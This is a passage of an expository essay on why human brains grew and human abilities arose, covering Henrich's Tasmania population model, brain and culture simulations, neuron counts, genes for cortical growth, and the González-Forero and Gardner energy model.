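Here *z̄* is the average skill, Δ*z̄* is its change, and *N* is the number of people who learn from one another. The typical copy falls short of the original by α, so α is large for skills that are hard to pick up. The spread of the copies is β, which is large when learners make very different mistakes or guesses. Euler's constant, 0.577, comes from the Gumbel distribution that Henrich used for the copies. This distribution is a lopsided bell-like curve with a long upper tail, so a few lucky learners do much better than the rest.

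In a Gumbel distribution with spread β, the best of *N* people is on average β ln *N* above the mean. If everyone copies that person, the typical copy is α lower, but the lucky copies in the upper tail raise the average by 0.577β. The average therefore changes by β ln *N* − α + 0.577β, which is Henrich's formula.

Average skill holds steady when Δ*z̄* is zero, so that ln *N* = α/β − 0.577. The critical population is therefore

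*N** = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Below *N** the skill decays, and above it the skill improves.

| α/β | Learners who surpass the person they copy | Critical population |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 in 1,100 | 616 |
| 8 | 1 in 3,000 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 1 in 8,100 | 4,550 |

Each additional unit of difficulty (α/β) multiplies the critical population by *e*, or about 2.7, so a rise from 7 to 9 multiplies it by more than seven. The same arithmetic suggests that numbers alone could not give chimpanzees a human kind of culture. If they copied so badly that α/β was 20, they would need a pool of about 270 million individuals. They would first have to copy better, which would lower α.

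### Tasmania

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about two dozen kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. The Tasmanians' ancestors had used a richer set. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. The Tasmanians also lost or never developed sewn winter clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs, although their stone tools got slightly better.

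About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact. Henrich puts *N* at 800 to 1,000 after excluding children, older adults who would no longer take up new practices, and the half of the population that did other work. By his formula, 1,000 people can maintain skills with α/β up to about 7.5, and 4,000 people up to about 8.9. A fall from 4,000 to 1,000 would therefore cause skills between those values to decline while easier ones kept improving, which would explain why bone tools vanished and stone tools did not.

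Some archaeologists argue that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed. One suggested that grease and ochre on the skin protected them from the weather better than clothes. Henrich answers by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived in a colder but otherwise similar place. The Fuegians used bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes, and they were more numerous and had contact with peoples to the north. In a ranking of 23 foraging groups by the complexity of their food-getting tools, the Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, who also lived on islands with little outside contact.

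The comparison with Tierra del Fuego is strong evidence against the idea that a cold coast makes such tools useless. The case for the model itself is weaker. Henrich designed it with Tasmania in mind, so its fit to Tasmania is not an independent test. He did not measure α or β for any real tool, but hoped that experimental archaeologists would. Some of the archaeological record is also disputed. Fish bones disappear from it about 3,800 years ago. Most archaeologists think this means the Tasmanians stopped fishing, but one has suggested that the earlier bones came from the stomachs of seals.

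### Toolkits, games and visiting

In 2010, Michelle Kline and Boyd compared how many kinds of tool ten societies in Oceania used to get food from the sea. Malekula, with 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. Going by these extremes, doubling the population adds about 24% to the toolkit. Contact with other islands seemed to help too. Chuuk had 9,200 people, a lot of contact and 40 kinds of tool, while the more isolated Manus had 13,000 people and 28 kinds. But the sample is small and has obvious exceptions. The Trobriand Islands, for example, had 8,000 people and plenty of contact but only 19 kinds.

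Experiments can vary group size while holding everything else fixed. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players could make an arrowhead, which was easy, or a fishing net, which was hard. They could also see how well others had done and copy their method. Larger groups were more likely to keep both skills and to improve them. A 2019 experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues had the opposite result. People who watched one predecessor make a paper aeroplane improved on the design over successive generations, while people who watched two or four did not, perhaps because they had too much to take in. Having more people to copy helps only if learners can tell whom to copy and remember what they saw.

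Members of a group may also have too much contact with each other. In 2016, Derex and Boyd gave groups of six a game in which the best virtual medicines required players to combine two separate lines of discovery. Groups in which everyone could see everyone else tended to settle on one line. When groups were divided into clusters that mixed only occasionally, they explored both lines and later combined them.

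Hunter-gatherers live similarly, in small bands whose members often visit other bands and move between them. Kim Hill and colleagues (2014) interviewed Ache people in Paraguay and Hadza people in Tanzania about whom they had met and what they had done together. They estimated that a man in either group would see more than 300 other men making tools in his lifetime, whereas a male chimpanzee interacts with only about 20 other males. An *N* of several hundred is therefore possible even for people who live in bands of about 30. Andrea Migliano and colleagues (2020) used wireless sensors to record who spent time with whom among the Agta, foragers in the Philippines, then simulated the spread of inventions through the resulting network. New combinations built up faster in the Agta network than in one where everyone was in contact with everyone else. No one knows when hominins began to visit other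 bands.

### Objections to the population model

Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects that the model makes strong assumptions about how skill varies and how selectively people learn. The critical population depends heavily on the shape of the distribution. If copies follow a normal distribution with the same average loss and standard deviation as in Henrich's case where α/β is 7, very lucky copies are much rarer, and the critical population rises from 616 to about two million. Henrich reached the same conclusion when he checked his result with a logistic distribution, but that distribution also has a long upper tail.

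The assumption that everyone copies the best person is also doubtful. Children often learn from their parents, and a person may not know who makes the best net. Henrich shows that if people copy their parents part of the time, skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same. But in his formula, children copy their parents without any loss of skill.

In 2016, Vaesen and colleagues went further and argued that population size does not explain the changes archaeologists have found. They pointed out that several studies of hunter-gatherers had found that toolkits vary with climate and the risk of going hungry, not with population size, whereas Kline and Boyd's result came from islands where people also farmed. Vaesen and colleagues also found no good evidence that populations grew before the bursts of invention that growth was supposed to have caused.

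Henrich, Boyd and several colleagues replied that their critics had misunderstood the theory, which doesn't claim that population is the only influence on tools. They also argued that what matters is how many people share ideas, which a census of one tribe or language group measures badly because hunter-gatherers also learn from neighbouring groups. This is a fair answer to the hunter-gatherer studies, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody can count the people who shared ideas 100,000 years ago. Small, isolated populations do seem to be at risk of losing their hardest skills, but there is much less evidence that population growth caused particular advances in prehistory.

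### How culture could enlarge brains

In all these cases, people had similar brains but differed in how much there was for them to learn. Culture can explain brain growth only if it also changed which brains natural selection favoured. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) propose that brains grew because they store and manage useful knowledge, whether an animal discovers it or copies it. As copied knowledge accumulates, a larger brain becomes more useful, and larger brains can hold still more knowledge.

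Muthukrishna and colleagues tested the idea with a simulation that started with 50 groups of ten individuals. Each individual inherits its brain size and its tendency to copy, with occasional mutations. It can learn from a parent and later from other adults, or it can learn alone, in which case what it learns depends on its brain size. It can never know more than its brain can hold. The risk of dying from having a brain rises with the square of the brain's size, so an individual with an empty brain of size 50 dies 25% of the time, and one with an empty brain of size 100 always dies. Knowledge reduces that risk, and groups that know more can also support more members. They ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years of human evolution.

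Most simulated species ended up learning mainly by themselves. A few entered a runaway process in which brains, knowledge and groups all grew together. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain had less than a 0.1% chance of discovering the group's average knowledge alone. Four conditions made this outcome more likely:

- Copying was very accurate. When the simulation began with individuals who already copied, they had to retain more than about 85% of what their model knew. When it began with individuals who learned alone, which is more realistic, they had to retain nearly 100%.
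- Reproduction was fairly equal, but not completely. If the best-informed individuals had nearly all the offspring, selection quickly produced large-brained individuals who learned alone, and these populations often died out. If knowledge made no difference to the number of offspring, selection was too weak.
- Individuals were good at learning alone, though not so good that they had no reason to copy. Someone had to discover the knowledge that others would later copy.
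- The surroundings were rich, in the sense that a little knowledge brought a large improvement in survival, for example by giving access to more food.

As in González-Forero and Gardner's model, knowledge that brings in food helps to feed the brain that stores it. The simulation also offers another explanation for Dunbar's correlation. Larger groups had more knowledge to copy, and more knowledge in turn supported larger groups. Among simulated species that relied on copying, brain size and group size had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates, even though the simulated individuals had no relationships to manage.

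The need for nearly perfect copying could explain why cumulative culture is so rare, but it doesn't explain how hominins came to copy so well. Muthukrishna and colleagues fixed the accuracy of copying in each run rather than letting it evolve. They also gave copiers a handicap, so the accuracy actually needed may be lower. They suggest that skills evolved for outwitting rivals, such as judging what others intend, may later have improved copying. If so, some of the pressures emphasized by the social view came before cumulative culture and helped make it possible.

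Markov and Markov (2020), in *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, simulate competing groups in which the capacity for culture can evolve. Individuals start with no memory for learned skills, and a child with a larger brain takes more resources to raise. Some skills make the whole group better at hunting. If there are 3,000 units of food, two groups with hunting efforts of 2,000 and 4,000 get 1,000 and 2,000 units. Other skills are tricks that get an individual a larger share of the group's food. Memory is limited, so learning more tricks leaves less room for hunting skills.

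Markov and Markov found that brains and culture could each make the other grow, and that this was more likely when culture included both kinds of skill than when it served only one purpose. Brains grew further when the ability to learn from others took up brain space and could handle complicated skills as easily as simple ones. They think language fits this description. Population growth and longer lives sped up the process. Competition between groups helped eliminate useless or harmful customs, which selection among individuals could not do.

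These simulations show that culture could have enlarged brains through a self-reinforcing process, the sort of cause that two million years of growth seem to require, but they don't show that it did. Both assume that a larger brain can hold more culture, and neither reproduces the long plateau in brain size. It is also uncertain how much culture early hominins had to learn. Herrmann and colleagues think the special human skills for culture had probably not yet evolved in *Homo erectus* one to two million years ago. If they are right, cumulative culture can explain the second phase of brain growth better than the first, although simpler social learning might have contributed from the start.

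### Learning how to learn from others

Accumulated culture depends on accurate copying. In *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018) and other work with colleagues, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that children acquire the skills of cultural learning, including imitation and understanding other minds, from the people around them. Most writers on the subject have assumed instead that humans evolved special mental equipment for copying.

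Heyes thinks imitation develops in much the same way as reading. Literate adults have an area of the brain that responds to written words, and they read without effort, as if they had evolved to do it. But writing is only about 5,000 years old and most people's ancestors could not read until recently, so reading must be a product of teaching and practice. To copy a facial expression, a baby has to connect the sight of someone else's face with the feeling of moving its own, and Heyes thinks it can learn this connection from mirrors and from adults who imitate it. In 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies repeatedly in their first nine weeks and found no evidence that they could imitate, contrary to earlier reports, though some researchers dispute their analysis.

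Understanding other minds may also depend on culture. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found in 2009 that older deaf signers in Nicaragua had trouble predicting what a person with a false belief would do. These signers used an early form of the country's sign language that had few signs for mental states. Their predictions improved over two years as they picked up such signs from younger signers. This shows that language can help adults reason about beliefs, but not that they lacked the ability before.

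Heyes accepts that genes account for some of the difference between people and apes. In her view, human babies are more sociable, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have better general abilities to learn and remember. Some inborn difference of this kind must exist, since apes raised in human homes learn more than other apes but never catch up with children. She claims that these modest differences are enough once a child is in a community that already knows how to teach and imitate.

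If Heyes is right, the German children's scores reflect their upbringing as well as their ancestry, as Leavens and colleagues suspected. Copying could also have become more accurate without any genetic change, as people found better ways to teach, and each improvement would have allowed their other skills to become more complicated.

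## Whether the human brain was enlarged or reorganised

Any inherited trait that makes people good at language, cooperation or copying must have a basis in the brain. Humans may have an ordinary primate brain with far more neurons, which improved many abilities together. Or particular changes may have mattered, such as new connections between regions or a longer period in which experience could shape the brain. Which of these is right affects how much of the growth in intelligence an energy explanation can cover, because extra neurons need extra fuel but rewiring existing ones may need very little.

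### Counting neurons

In 2005, the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent found a way to count neurons by dissolving brains in detergent, which breaks down the cells but leaves their nuclei intact. Shaking spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so a small sample gives the total, and a stain for the protein NeuN shows which nuclei came from neurons. *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* applied this method to eight species of carnivore and found that brain size was a poor guide to the number of neurons.

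The relationship between brain mass and the number of neurons also differs between groups of mammals. In rodents, ten times as many neurons make a brain about 35 times heavier, because the neurons get larger too. In primates, the same increase makes the brain only about 11 times heavier. If brain mass is proportional to *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of neurons, then *b* is about 1.54 in rodents and 1.04 in primates. A mouse has about 70 million neurons in a brain of 0.4 grams, so a rodent with 86 billion would need a brain of more than 20 kilograms.

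Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, calls the human brain a "linearly scaled-up primate brain" because it has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. A macaque has about 6.4 billion neurons in 87 grams of brain, and by the scaling rule for primates, a 1.5-kilogram brain should have nearly 100 billion. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted an average of 86 billion in four men with brains of about that weight. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* adds that humans have the usual primate ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to neurons elsewhere in the brain. Gorillas are as heavy as people but have brains a third of the size. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, suggest that this may be because great apes have exceptionally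 large bodies, rather than because humans have exceptionally large brains.

With only four brains counted, the average for men could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion neurons, according to *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024). The only other study Goriely found, of five women aged 71 to 84, gave an average of 67 billion. The lightest of the five brains, at 1.01 kilograms, had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest, at 1.40 kilograms, had 63 billion. The scaling view still holds, because neither group had more neurons than the primate rule predicts, which is about 85 billion for the women's average brain weight. But calculations that use the neuron count are less secure. Using 67 billion lowers the estimate of the extra energy a human brain needs compared with a chimpanzee's from about 350 kilocalories a day to 235.

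A large total number of neurons doesn't guarantee human abilities either. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, 251 billion of them in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Herculano-Houzel (2016), in *The human advantage*, attributes human ability to the cortex instead and claims that no other species has as many neurons there. The usual figure for the human cortex is 16 billion, but *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion.

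In 2014, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex. They counted cells in thin slices under a microscope, so their figure may not be directly comparable with counts made by other methods. If it is roughly right, either having many cortical neurons is not enough for humanlike intelligence, or pilot whales have abilities that are hard to notice in an animal without hands.

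### More capacity for everything

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, state the scale view in psychological terms. They define information capacity as how much information a mind can store, and pass between systems such as memory and attention, in a given time. They think an inherited increase in this capacity, without any new faculty for grammar or for inferring what others think, is enough to explain what is unique about human thought. If so, people should do better than other animals even on simple tasks that don't involve language or society.

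| Task | Humans | Other primates |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the odd object out of three, to 90% accuracy | 203 trials at ages 3 to 5, 96 at age 6 | Chimpanzees 2,208 trials, monkeys 3,508 |
| Telling sequences apart, to 90% accuracy | 30 trials | Macaques 400 trials |
| Learning a large set of pictures | More than 2,500 in about five hours | Baboons 3,500 to 5,000 in three to five years |

Human adults can name what they see, which may help them on such tasks. Still, the differences are large, and a special faculty for social life would not predict them.

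Cantlon and Piantadosi also argue that a modest increase in memory can make a new kind of thinking possible. Someone who can hold only three items might remember ABA, but no rule for it is shorter than the sequence itself. With four items, ABAB becomes "AB, twice", a rule that also applies to CDCD and to longer sequences. Cantlon and Piantadosi had a computer program search for the shortest rule that generates each possible sequence. When the program could handle at most four or five items, it generally found no rule shorter than the sequence. Analogies require a similar minimum capacity, because "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" relates four things.

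The bonobo Kanzi's difficulties with language fit this argument. He could tell "put some water in the Coke" from "put some Coke in the water", so he understood something about word order. He had trouble with requests such as "give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which add another item to remember. Researchers compared him with a young girl over nine months. Her average utterance grew from 1.91 units of meaning to 3.19, while his stayed at about 1.15.

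They find a mathematical parallel in the theory of computation. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, can recognise only patterns that need a fixed amount of memory. It can check that letters alternate, as in ABABAB, by remembering only the previous letter, but it cannot check that a run of As is followed by the same number of Bs, because counting the As takes more memory as the run gets longer. This threshold is real, but it concerns how memory grows with the input. A brain's memory has a fixed limit, so the theorem supports the argument only by analogy.

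Herrmann and colleagues' results from children and chimpanzees are more of a problem for the theory. A general difference in capacity should have appeared on every kind of task, yet the chimpanzees matched the children on physical tasks and fell far behind on copying. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that copying demands more capacity than learning by oneself, because the learner has to keep up with someone else. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure. Without an independent measure, one could explain any failure by apes by saying that the task needs more capacity.

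Their evidence from childhood also complicates the link between capacity and the number of neurons. Between the ages of three and five, children get better at relating several things at once, and this accounts for 80% of the age-related differences in how well they understand false beliefs. But Cantlon and Piantadosi say that the number of cortical neurons is set before birth. A five-year-old therefore has more capacity than a three-year-old without having more neurons. Capacity must depend partly on how neurons mature and connect, so evolution could have raised it by changing either, as well as by adding neurons.

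### Connections, shape and pace

The strongest evidence for reorganisation concerns the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of nerve fibres that links language areas in the frontal and temporal lobes. In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues traced it in humans, chimpanzees and macaques with scans that track the movement of water along fibres. They found a thick branch in humans, running to parts of the temporal lobe involved in word meaning, that was much smaller or absent in the other species.

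Growth alone could explain some differences in wiring, since regions move apart as the cortex expands. In 2020, Nicole Eichert and colleagues tested this by aligning maps of the cortex in the three species and predicting where each bundle would end if its regions had only expanded and shifted. The predictions worked for several other bundles but failed for the arcuate fasciculus, so something besides expansion must have changed it. Scans can't show what signals the fibres carry or when the change happened. In 2025, Yannick Becker and colleagues reported a weaker form of the human branch in chimpanzees, which suggests that evolution strengthened an existing connection.

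The human prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that helps with planning, may have an unusual layout without having an unusual number of neurons. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports that Mariana Gabi and colleagues found no relative increase in the number of human prefrontal neurons. But *The prefrontal cortex* reports that working memory takes up most of the side of this region in macaques and only the rear part in humans, which leaves room for other functions.

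Skulls also changed shape. de Sousa and colleagues describe the braincase of present-day people as globular, with a taller front, bulging sides and a rounded back that houses a large cerebellum. For *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018), Simon Neubauer, Jean-Jacques Hublin and Philipp Gunz scanned 20 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls. Brain size was within today's range 300,000 years ago, but the skulls were longer and lower. They gradually became rounder and reached today's range of shapes between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, while art and ornaments were becoming more common.

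The rounding happens around birth, when the brain grows fast and forms many connections, so Neubauer and colleagues suspect a change in early brain development. But Christoph Zollikofer and colleagues argued in 2022, after studying skulls from Herto in Ethiopia, that smaller faces and changes in the base of the skull had reshaped the braincase. The brain may have changed shape to fit it.

Human brains also mature more slowly. De Sousa and colleagues report that the cortex acquires its myelin, the fatty insulation that speeds up signals, later in humans than in chimpanzees, although connections between neurons form on a similar schedule. Brain anatomy also depends more on surroundings and less on genes in humans than in chimpanzees. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses the hypothesis that human babies spend their first year watching the people who care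 for them because they are alert but can't yet move around, whereas young chimpanzees can soon explore alone. If this is right, slow physical development helps make children good social learners, as Heyes's account requires, without any special circuit for imitation.

### Genes of cortical growth

Cortical neurons come from dividing cells in the embryo. If every founding cell divides in two each round, *k* extra rounds multiply the number of neurons by 2^*k*. Going from a chimpanzee's 28 billion neurons to a human's 86 billion takes only 1.6 extra rounds, since 2^1.6 is about 3. Real development is less regular, but the arithmetic shows how a few genetic changes could greatly enlarge a brain.

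ARHGAP11B, a partial copy of an older gene, arose on the human line about five million years ago, after the split from chimpanzees. In 2015, Marta Florio and colleagues switched it on in the brains of mouse embryos. The cells that produce neurons multiplied, and in about half the embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. In 2020, Michael Heide and colleagues put the gene into marmosets and found that the fetuses had a larger, more folded cortex. For ethical reasons, they did not let any be born.

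In 2021, Lei Xing and colleagues reported that adult mice with the gene had a larger cortex, were less anxious and adapted better when a task required them to update what they had learned. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an effect on thought. But lower anxiety could itself change how an animal performs. The results also may not apply to humans, and nobody knows what a human without the gene would be like.

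The NOTCH2NL genes, which became active in human ancestors about three to four million years ago, keep neuron-producing cells dividing for longer. In 2018, Ian Fiddes and colleagues deleted them from human stem cells and grew the cells into organoids, which are small clumps of brain-like tissue. The cells turned into neurons sooner, leaving fewer to go on dividing. In the same year, Ikuo Suzuki and colleagues added one of the genes to human cortical cells, and the pool of dividing cells expanded. Organoids have no behaviour, so they can't show how the genes affect it. People who lack the stretch of chromosome around these genes often have small heads, and people with an extra copy often have large ones, but both conditions raise the risk of developmental disorders. These effects may not come from NOTCH2NL, because the stretch also contains other genes.

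Neanderthals had both ARHGAP11B and NOTCH2NL, but they differed from nearly all living people in TKTL1, a gene for a metabolic enzyme. The modern and Neanderthal versions of its protein differ by a single amino acid. Anneline Pinson and colleagues (2022) found that the modern version increased one type of neuron-producing cell in mouse embryos, while the Neanderthal version did not. When they edited human organoids to carry the Neanderthal version, the organoids had fewer of these cells and made fewer neurons. Roberto Herai and colleagues objected in 2023 that some people today carry the older version, with no known effect on their abilities. The experiments show an effect on developing cells, but give little reason to think that Neanderthals were less intelligent.

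All three discoveries concern the number of neurons, so they support the scale view more than the reorganisation view. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that geneticists have found no comparable evidence for circuits devoted to language or to understanding other minds. The genes FOXP2 and NOVA1 affect vocal behaviour in animals, but neither is known to build such a circuit.

### How brain cells use fuel

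Human brain cells may also work differently from a chimpanzee's. *Astrocytes Drive Divergent Metabolic Gene Expression in Humans and Chimpanzees* (Zintel, Pizzollo and colleagues, 2023) measured gene activity in brain cells grown from the stem cells of three people and three chimpanzees. Activity differed between the species for 5.8% of genes in neurons and 12.2% in astrocytes, the cells that supply neurons with fuel. Genes that help to carry glucose were more active in the human cells, while the chimpanzee cells had more active genes for moving lactate, another fuel.

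If human cells do take in more glucose, the number of neurons does not fully explain the brain's high energy use, as it would if each neuron used a fixed amount. The extra fuel would then have supported a different kind of tissue as well as more of it. But Zintel and colleagues measured gene activity, not fuel use, and their results depended on which genes they grouped together. One standard list of genes for the final stage of releasing energy was more active in human astrocytes, and another was more active in chimpanzee astrocytes. Some changes may even save energy. De Sousa and colleagues mention evidence that certain human cortical neurons use less energy to process information because less potassium flows through their membranes.

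### Able species with small brains

*Homo floresiensis* and *Homo naledi* lived within the last few hundred thousand years with brains about a third the size of ours. By the primate rule, *floresiensis* would have had roughly 30 billion neurons, close to the estimate for a chimpanzee, and *naledi* about 37 billion. If ability depended only on the number of neurons, neither species should have been able to do much that apes cannot.

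At Liang Bua, the cave on Flores where excavators found *floresiensis*, stone tools go back about 190,000 years, long before any sign of modern humans there, so *floresiensis* almost certainly made them. It is less clear how much skill this took, because most of the tools are simple flakes, much like million-year-old ones found on the island. Claims that *floresiensis* used fire have weakened, because later dating showed that the clearest traces of fire in the cave are more recent than the last known *floresiensis* remains.

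The claims about *naledi* go further and have weaker support. In 2023, Lee Berger and colleagues proposed that it had buried its dead deep in the Rising Star cave system in South Africa and engraved the walls. María Martinón-Torres and colleagues replied that the supposed graves could be natural hollows in which bodies had decayed, and that nobody had dated the engravings. The burial claim also required the soil around the bones to differ from the soil nearby, but Kimberly Foecke and colleagues reanalysed the chemical data in 2024 and found no sign that it did. Berger's team has since published a longer defence. Until the dispute is settled, burial by *naledi* is weak evidence that a small brain can support complex behaviour.

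Ralph Holloway and colleagues found in 2018 that the surface of *Homo naledi*'s frontal lobes, preserved as marks inside the skull, resembled that of other *Homo* species more than that of apes. If so, the human pattern of folds did not depend on a large brain. We do not know whether the pattern came with any human abilities.

### Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*

Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, so if intelligence depended only on brain size, they should have been about as clever as us. They may have been, since they made glue from birch bark, hunted large animals and survived for hundreds of thousands of years in difficult climates. Takanori Kochiyama and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Neanderthals had a relatively smaller cerebellum than early *Homo sapiens*, but the estimate depended on fitting models of living people's brains into Neanderthal skulls.

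Our own species is a better test of whether size was enough. Neubauer and colleagues found that brains had reached their present size by 300,000 years ago, but for much of the next 200,000 years people made tools similar to those of Neanderthals, so something other than size must explain why their tools later changed. The brain may have been reorganised, as Neubauer and colleagues infer from rounder skulls, or larger and better connected populations may have kept more of what their members invented. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups, so under Henrich's model they would have struggled to keep difficult skills however clever they were.

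### Whether brains have shrunk

Many anthropologists believe that human brains have become smaller since the last ice age, perhaps by about 10%. Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues (2021) looked for turning points in measurements of 985 skulls and dated the decline to only 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people in complex societies could rely on specialists, writing and group decisions, and so needed smaller brains. They compared humans with ants, whose brains vary with how a colony divides its work.

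Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski (2022) reanalysed the data and found no such decline. More than half of the skulls came from the last century, and only 23 covered the period between 3,000 and 1,000 years ago. Those 23 came from places as far apart as England, Mali and China, where complex societies arose at different times. Villmoare and Grabowski concluded that brain size had been stable for about 300,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues replied in 2023 that brains had shrunk, and that the open questions were when and why. The objection to the 3,000-year date is strong, because 23 skulls are too few to date a turning point so exactly, but it doesn't rule out an earlier or slower decline.

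On either account, writing and cities did not require larger brains. The ability to use systems of signs may be much older than both. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* examined sequences of marks made by early hunter-gatherers in Central Europe. It found that the marks, whose meaning is unknown, could have carried about as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, the record-keeping signs that preceded writing in Mesopotamia.

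### Ability without a larger brain

Among people today, brain size and mental ability are only loosely related. Gideon Nave and colleagues found in 2019 that brain volume and scores on a short reasoning test had a correlation of 0.19 in about 13,600 British adults, so volume accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores. Differences in brain size between people are small compared with the growth over two million years, and that growth may have mattered much more. But how well a person's brain works evidently depends on more than its size.

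An increase in brain size is also an uncertain guide to how many neurons a lineage gained. Marhounová, Kotrschal and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial selection on brain size leads to matching changes*, found that guppies bred for larger brains had more neurons. *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, however, found no link between brain size and neuron number among 19 ordinary mice. The guppy study is the closer parallel to hominin evolution because both involve selection over generations, so hominins probably did gain neurons as their skulls expanded.

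If ability can increase without an increase in brain size, the dates of brain growth do not show when hominins became more able. The brain's connections might have changed during the long plateau in size after 1.5 million years ago, and the improvements of the last 100,000 years might be partly due to changes that added no volume. An energy supply large enough for a bigger brain would then explain only part of the growth in ability. The social, linguistic and cultural explanations would also be harder to test, because selection for any of these skills could have changed the brain's connections without leaving a mark on the skull.

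## What happens when the causes are put into one model

It is hard to separate causes from effects by comparing living species, and the results can change when the data do. *Correction for “Coevolution of cultural intelligence, extended life history, sociality, and brain size in primates”* reports that Street, Navarrete and colleagues had entered some body weights wrongly. With the right weights, they no longer found a link between relative brain size and group size, lifespan or social learning. In 2018, González-Forero and Gardner instead wrote equations for how a female's brain and body grow and how much energy each tissue needs, then calculated which sizes natural selection would favour if females faced different mixtures of problems.

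Richard McElreath, in *Sizing up human brain evolution* (2018), compares explaining brain evolution to explaining the design of racing cars. Correlating engine size with a car's weight and shape would explain little about its design. It is better to use physical laws to predict which combination of features works best. If the prediction fails, researchers can look for the faulty assumption.

### How the model works

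The model divides a female's body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else, such as muscle and gut. It counts only ovarian follicles that are about to release an egg as reproductive tissue. At each age, she uses energy to maintain the tissue she has and uses the rest to grow. The trait that evolves in the model is her inherited growth strategy, which determines how she divides this growth among the three tissues.

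Her energy budget at rest is

*E* = *K* × *e* × *M*^0.74

Here *M* is her body mass, *K* is a constant, and *e* is the proportion of the available energy that she obtains. A heavier body has a larger energy budget, so growing tissue that needs little energy can help to support a brain that needs a lot.

She increases *e* by learning. Half of her brain's energy goes to learning and remembering skills for getting food, which González-Forero and Gardner measure in terabytes. In the version of the model that fits modern humans, a terabyte of skill takes 250 megajoules to learn and 50 megajoules a year to remember. A brain of 1.28 kilograms uses about 400 megajoules a year, so about 200 go to skills, enough to maintain 200 / 50 = 4 terabytes.

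She uses the same skills for four kinds of challenge:

- **Ecological:** she tries to get food alone.
- **Cooperative:** she and a partner try to get food together.
- **Between individuals:** she competes with one rival for food.
- **Between groups:** she and a partner compete with two rivals.

She succeeds *c* / (*c* + *d*) of the time, where *c* is her competence and *d* is the difficulty of the challenge. The difficulty of ecological and cooperative challenges is fixed. In competitive challenges, it depends on her rivals' competence, so it rises as the population becomes more skilled. When a young female fails, she can still get some food with her mother's help, which fades almost to nothing by age 20.

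In the model, the risk of death is the same at every age, and a female's fertility depends on how much follicle tissue she has. González-Forero and Gardner looked for a growth strategy that no rare alternative could beat. They started with a population that shared one strategy, calculated which similar strategy would leave the most offspring in that population, and gave it to everyone. They repeated this until the strategy stopped changing.

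### Measured, chosen and fitted values

| Values | Where they came from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Estimates from published data | Upkeep of brain tissue, size at birth, risk of death |
| 9 | Choices within a plausible range | Cost of memory, difficulty of getting food, mother's help |
| 4 | Varied to find the best match | Shares of the four kinds of challenge |

The estimate that brain tissue needs 313 megajoules per kilogram a year for upkeep is fairly secure. González-Forero and Gardner checked it against two other data sets, which gave 342 and 370. Their estimate of the energy that memory requires is much less certain. They based it on cells in the rat cerebellum that store patterns of movement, for which estimates range from 32 to 12,614 megajoules per terabyte a year, and used a figure of 50, near the bottom of that range.

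González-Forero and Gardner had no measurements for the upkeep of follicles, so they used 2,697 megajoules per kilogram a year, which came from the oxygen use of human egg cells and the dry weight of mouse eggs. Using the volume of human eggs instead gives 71 or 29, depending on which parts of the egg one counts. Values between 70 and 2,700 give nearly the same adult brain and body, but below 70 the predicted life no longer looks human, with brain growth continuing into old age. They kept the high figure because it gave a more realistic adolescence. That is reasonable, but it means they chose the value partly for its results.

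The way they chose the nine uncertain values matters more for the dispute over causes. They used values that reproduced human growth well when every challenge was ecological, then held those values fixed while adding social challenges. This gave the ecological explanation an advantage, because the calculation started from a purely ecological case already close to the human one. If they had adjusted the values and the challenges together, they might have found other mixtures that worked as well.

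### The mixture that fits humans

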